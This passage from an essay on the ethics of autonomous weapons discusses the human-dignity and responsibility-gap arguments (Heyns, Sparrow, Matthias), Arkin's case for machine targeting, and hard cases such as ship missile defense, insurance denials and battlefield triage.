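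Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, took up the argument in a 2013 report he wrote as the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings. He wrote that robotic surgery already affects life and death, but that surgical robots don't decide to kill. He thought machines should not have the power to make that decision because they lack "morality and mortality".

Heyns (2017) adds that a machine can't understand what a life is worth, so it treats the person it kills as an object to be destroyed. The target also loses any chance, however small, of appealing to the enemy's humanity. In ordinary war, an attack must be legal and a human must consider it warranted. Fully autonomous weapons remove the second condition. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came across a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. He could have shot it down and earned a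 medal, but he escorted it to safety.

Heyns also objects to deciding on deaths in advance and in the abstract. He compares programming a weapon to passing a mandatory death penalty law, which fixes the sentence before any judge has considered the defendant. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the defense minister to order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court reasoned in part that this would violate the dignity of the people on board, even though it might save others.

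Critics of the dignity argument reply that a missile doesn't understand death either. A frightened soldier who fires at a moving shadow hasn't considered the value of a life, and someone who kills for revenge may understand that value very well. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend human dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She therefore advises their opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

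Heyns answers the missile case well by pointing out that a person chose where to send it. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process, but not necessarily before every shot. The frightened soldier is a harder case for him, because he can say only that the soldier might have held back, while a machine set to use all the force the law allows never would. He concedes that many people under attack in modern war have no real chance to plead for their lives. The children in Minab had none, although people approved the strike. He still argues that even a slim hope of mercy matters, and that people who know a machine may kill them live with less dignity.

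Heyns would prohibit autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians, just as human rights law prohibits torture even if it might save lives. But torture inflicts a wrong that would not otherwise happen, whereas a fighter whom a machine lawfully kills might otherwise have been killed by a soldier. It isn't clear why nearby civilians should accept a greater risk of death so that a person, rather than a machine, decides to kill the fighter. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether such weapons could, under some conditions, show people basic respect.

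The most persuasive part of the dignity argument is about mercy, and it is partly empirical. If soldiers often spare people whom they could lawfully kill, replacing them with autonomous weapons would lead to more deaths. But it might save lives if soldiers more often kill people whom they should have spared, and neither kind of case is easy to count.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias describes a different problem, and his main examples are all civilian. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally passes control of a machine to its operator by explaining what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a fault. But a machine that keeps learning can change its own rules during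 use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame either.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its developers make it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accept more false alarms in exchange. If it diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, the patient may suffer emotionally and financially, even though the developers did their best and disclosed the program's limits. An expert can't check each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places where no expert is available. Matthias didn't think society could realistically give up such machines.

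Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war and concluded that deploying such weapons would be wrong. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they can't predict everything that a learning system will do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
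- The commander sent the aircraft into battle but did not control its choice of target.
- The machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. It would then be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone from danger.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently of their commanders but aren't mature enough to take full responsibility for what they do. He thinks someone must be able to answer for every death in war, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. He also thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If nobody can fairly be held responsible, the army must either leave the relatives without an answer or punish an officer for something the officer couldn't control.

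Armies usually reply that the commander accepts the risk by ordering the weapon into action, as with an artillery shell that may land in the wrong place. Sparrow objects that this becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The law of command responsibility may not help either. In his report for the United Nations, Heyns explains that commanders are answerable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent it, or if they failed to punish it afterward. He doubts that commanders will understand complex software well enough to be held responsible on this basis.

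But even if commanders aren't guilty of the machine's choice, they are guilty of recklessness if they send a weapon with unpredictable behavior to a place where soldiers might surrender. If the weapon was thoroughly tested and the failure was a freak event, perhaps nobody is to blame, but that can also happen with a defective shell.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Blaming this person would be less unfair because they would have volunteered. The arrangement would give victims' relatives someone to hold responsible, but not necessarily an explanation, and it wouldn't help the volunteer prevent a failure that no one could foresee.

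*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the idea that a weapon could make real decisions without being responsible for them. It argues that a weapon's outputs are really the decisions of the people who built and deployed it, unless the weapon is a genuine agent and can be held responsible itself. This argument fits today's targeting software fairly well, since many people make the decisions that lead to a strike.

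When many people are involved in a strike, each can blame the others. In Minab, analysts, commanders and the officials who cut the civilian-protection teams all played a part, and all of them could explain what they did. If nobody ever answers for the strike, it will probably be because the Pentagon didn't make them, not because the software made it impossible to assign blame.

The responsibility gap is not a strong reason to single out targeting. Sparrow himself extends the problem to a fighter pilot who relies on AI to mark other aircraft as friendly or hostile, and a radiologist who relies on software to read a scan is in a similar position. Sparrow also claims that an army owes something to the people it kills on purpose, and that claim is specific to war.

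### The case for automated targeting

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", which would check each planned attack against the law and the mission's rules and block any that they prohibited. He also argued that robots wouldn't panic or seek revenge. Since a robot doesn't need to protect itself, it could approach an unidentified person and hold its fire until that person shot at it.

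Arkin argued that robots could be imperfect and still behave better than human soldiers. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating noncombatants.

Asaro replies that software good enough to do this could advise soldiers instead of replacing them. Advisory software would keep much of the benefit, especially if it could block an attack but not start one. It would not help if the enemy jammed the connection between a robot and its operator, or if the operator approved whatever the software suggested.

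*Crimes of dispassion* questions whether calmer killing is more humane. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanize the people who use them as well as their targets, and that authorization and routine further weaken moral restraint. A robot that never acts in anger would not prevent atrocities that officials plan calmly. Heyns pointed out in 2013 that more frequent wars could kill more people in total, even if each war caused fewer deaths.

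Some early doubts about the technology look weaker now. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known program could draw insight from contradictory legal perspectives, and that this might be impossible. Language models now routinely draft arguments for both sides of a case. This doesn't prove Arkin right, though, because writing a legal argument is very different from recognizing a surrender through smoke. Heyns suggests testing whether experts can tell the results of human targeting from those of machine targeting. He would also scrutinize machines more closely than the average soldier, even if the standard stayed the same. An army could begin such tests with recorded cases that included farmers, ambulances and soldiers trying to surrender.

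In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) takes the ethical case for autonomous targeting more seriously than he had before. He argues that in some restricted settings it is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, although he also defends the intuition that there is something wrong with such targeting.

An enemy's speed is another argument for autonomy. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that survival, especially in air combat, might soon depend on decisions made faster than a person can make them. An enemy can also jam or destroy the links that keep a human operator in control. Once one country removes its operators, its rivals have a strong incentive to do the same.

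This is a good argument when the enemy sets the pace, but not when attackers create the time pressure themselves. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that uses AI to shorten the time for checking targets can't cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* notes that slowing down is a recognized way to reduce civilian casualties. The planners of the attack on Iran chose their own pace, and the school in Minab posed no imminent threat.

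### Four hard cases

Four cases help to separate the features that people object to, because each case has some of them and lacks others.

| Case | Can kill | Intended to harm the person | Leaves only seconds or minutes | No useful appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic defense | If the target has a crew | Usually not, since most targets are missiles | Yes | Yes |
| Strike planned for months | Yes | Yes, if the person is the target | No | Yes |
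| Insurer's refusal of vital treatment | Yes | No, but the insurer saves money | No | If the patient dies first |
| Battlefield triage | Yes | No | Often | Usually |

If a ship detects a missile 25 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second, the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits, or about 28 seconds if it flies three times as fast. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at such missiles automatically. Asaro, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that a treaty might exempt missile defenses. Shooting down a missile doesn't violate anyone's dignity, and a captain who activates the gun in open sea, with no friendly aircraft nearby, has already made the important judgment. Wood (2026) calls systems like this "will-extending" because limits set before launch can keep them under their users' control. He compares them to a thermostat, which keeps a room at the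 temperature its owner chose.

Automated defensive fire puts people at risk if a crewed aircraft comes within range. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American plane towing a practice target, though both crew members ejected and survived. But human judgment isn't always safer when decisions must be made this quickly. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed it was descending toward them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

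When a strike is planned for months, the planners can't cite the enemy's speed as a reason to skip human review. They have time to photograph the building repeatedly, consult lawyers and ask someone to argue against the attack. If they study the building and choose it themselves, the argument that automated killing violates human dignity is weak, even if the missile flies there on its own. The argument is much stronger if software picks the building from thousands and nobody looks closely. The facts can also change during months of planning, so somebody has to check them again shortly before the strike.

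Heyns describes a case where more autonomy might save lives. An enemy commander is in a building with civilians, and the attacker could either bomb the building or send in a weapon that finds and kills only him. Heyns thinks the weapon could be under meaningful human control, since a person chose the target and it would strike soon afterward in a confined space. He would still consider banning such weapons if armies were likely to misuse them elsewhere.

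An insurer's refusal can be just as lethal. In December 2007, Cigna refused to cover a liver transplant for Nataline Sarkisyan, a 17-year-old who had been treated for leukemia, because it considered the procedure experimental. The company reversed its decision after public protests, but she died within hours. People made that decision, and a transplant might not have saved her. But software could recommend a similar refusal, and a successful appeal could again come too late to help the patient.

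Battlefield triage has even more in common with targeting. After an explosion, a medic may have only minutes to decide whom to treat first, and some people may die because they have to wait. An unconscious soldier can't object to the decision. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a program called In the Moment to develop software for decisions like these, in which experts may disagree about the right answer. Yet a medic, unlike a commander choosing targets, is trying to save as many people as possible. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first, so software that ranked wounded enemies last because they were enemies would violate it.

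The triage case suggests that neither lethality nor speed is the main objection to automated targeting. Lethality makes a decision more serious, but people accept many medical decisions that can kill. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that arguments for a ban aren't generally limited to lethal weapons. Speed can be a reason to accept automation, as on the ship.

Hostility and the lack of an appeal matter most when they occur together. A medic hopes a silent patient can be saved and will look for signs of it. Officers who need targets have less reason to look for evidence that a building is a school, and the people inside can't provide it. Insurance denials fall between these cases, and are closer to targeting when the insurer gains more from refusing care and when patients are less likely to live long enough to win an appeal.
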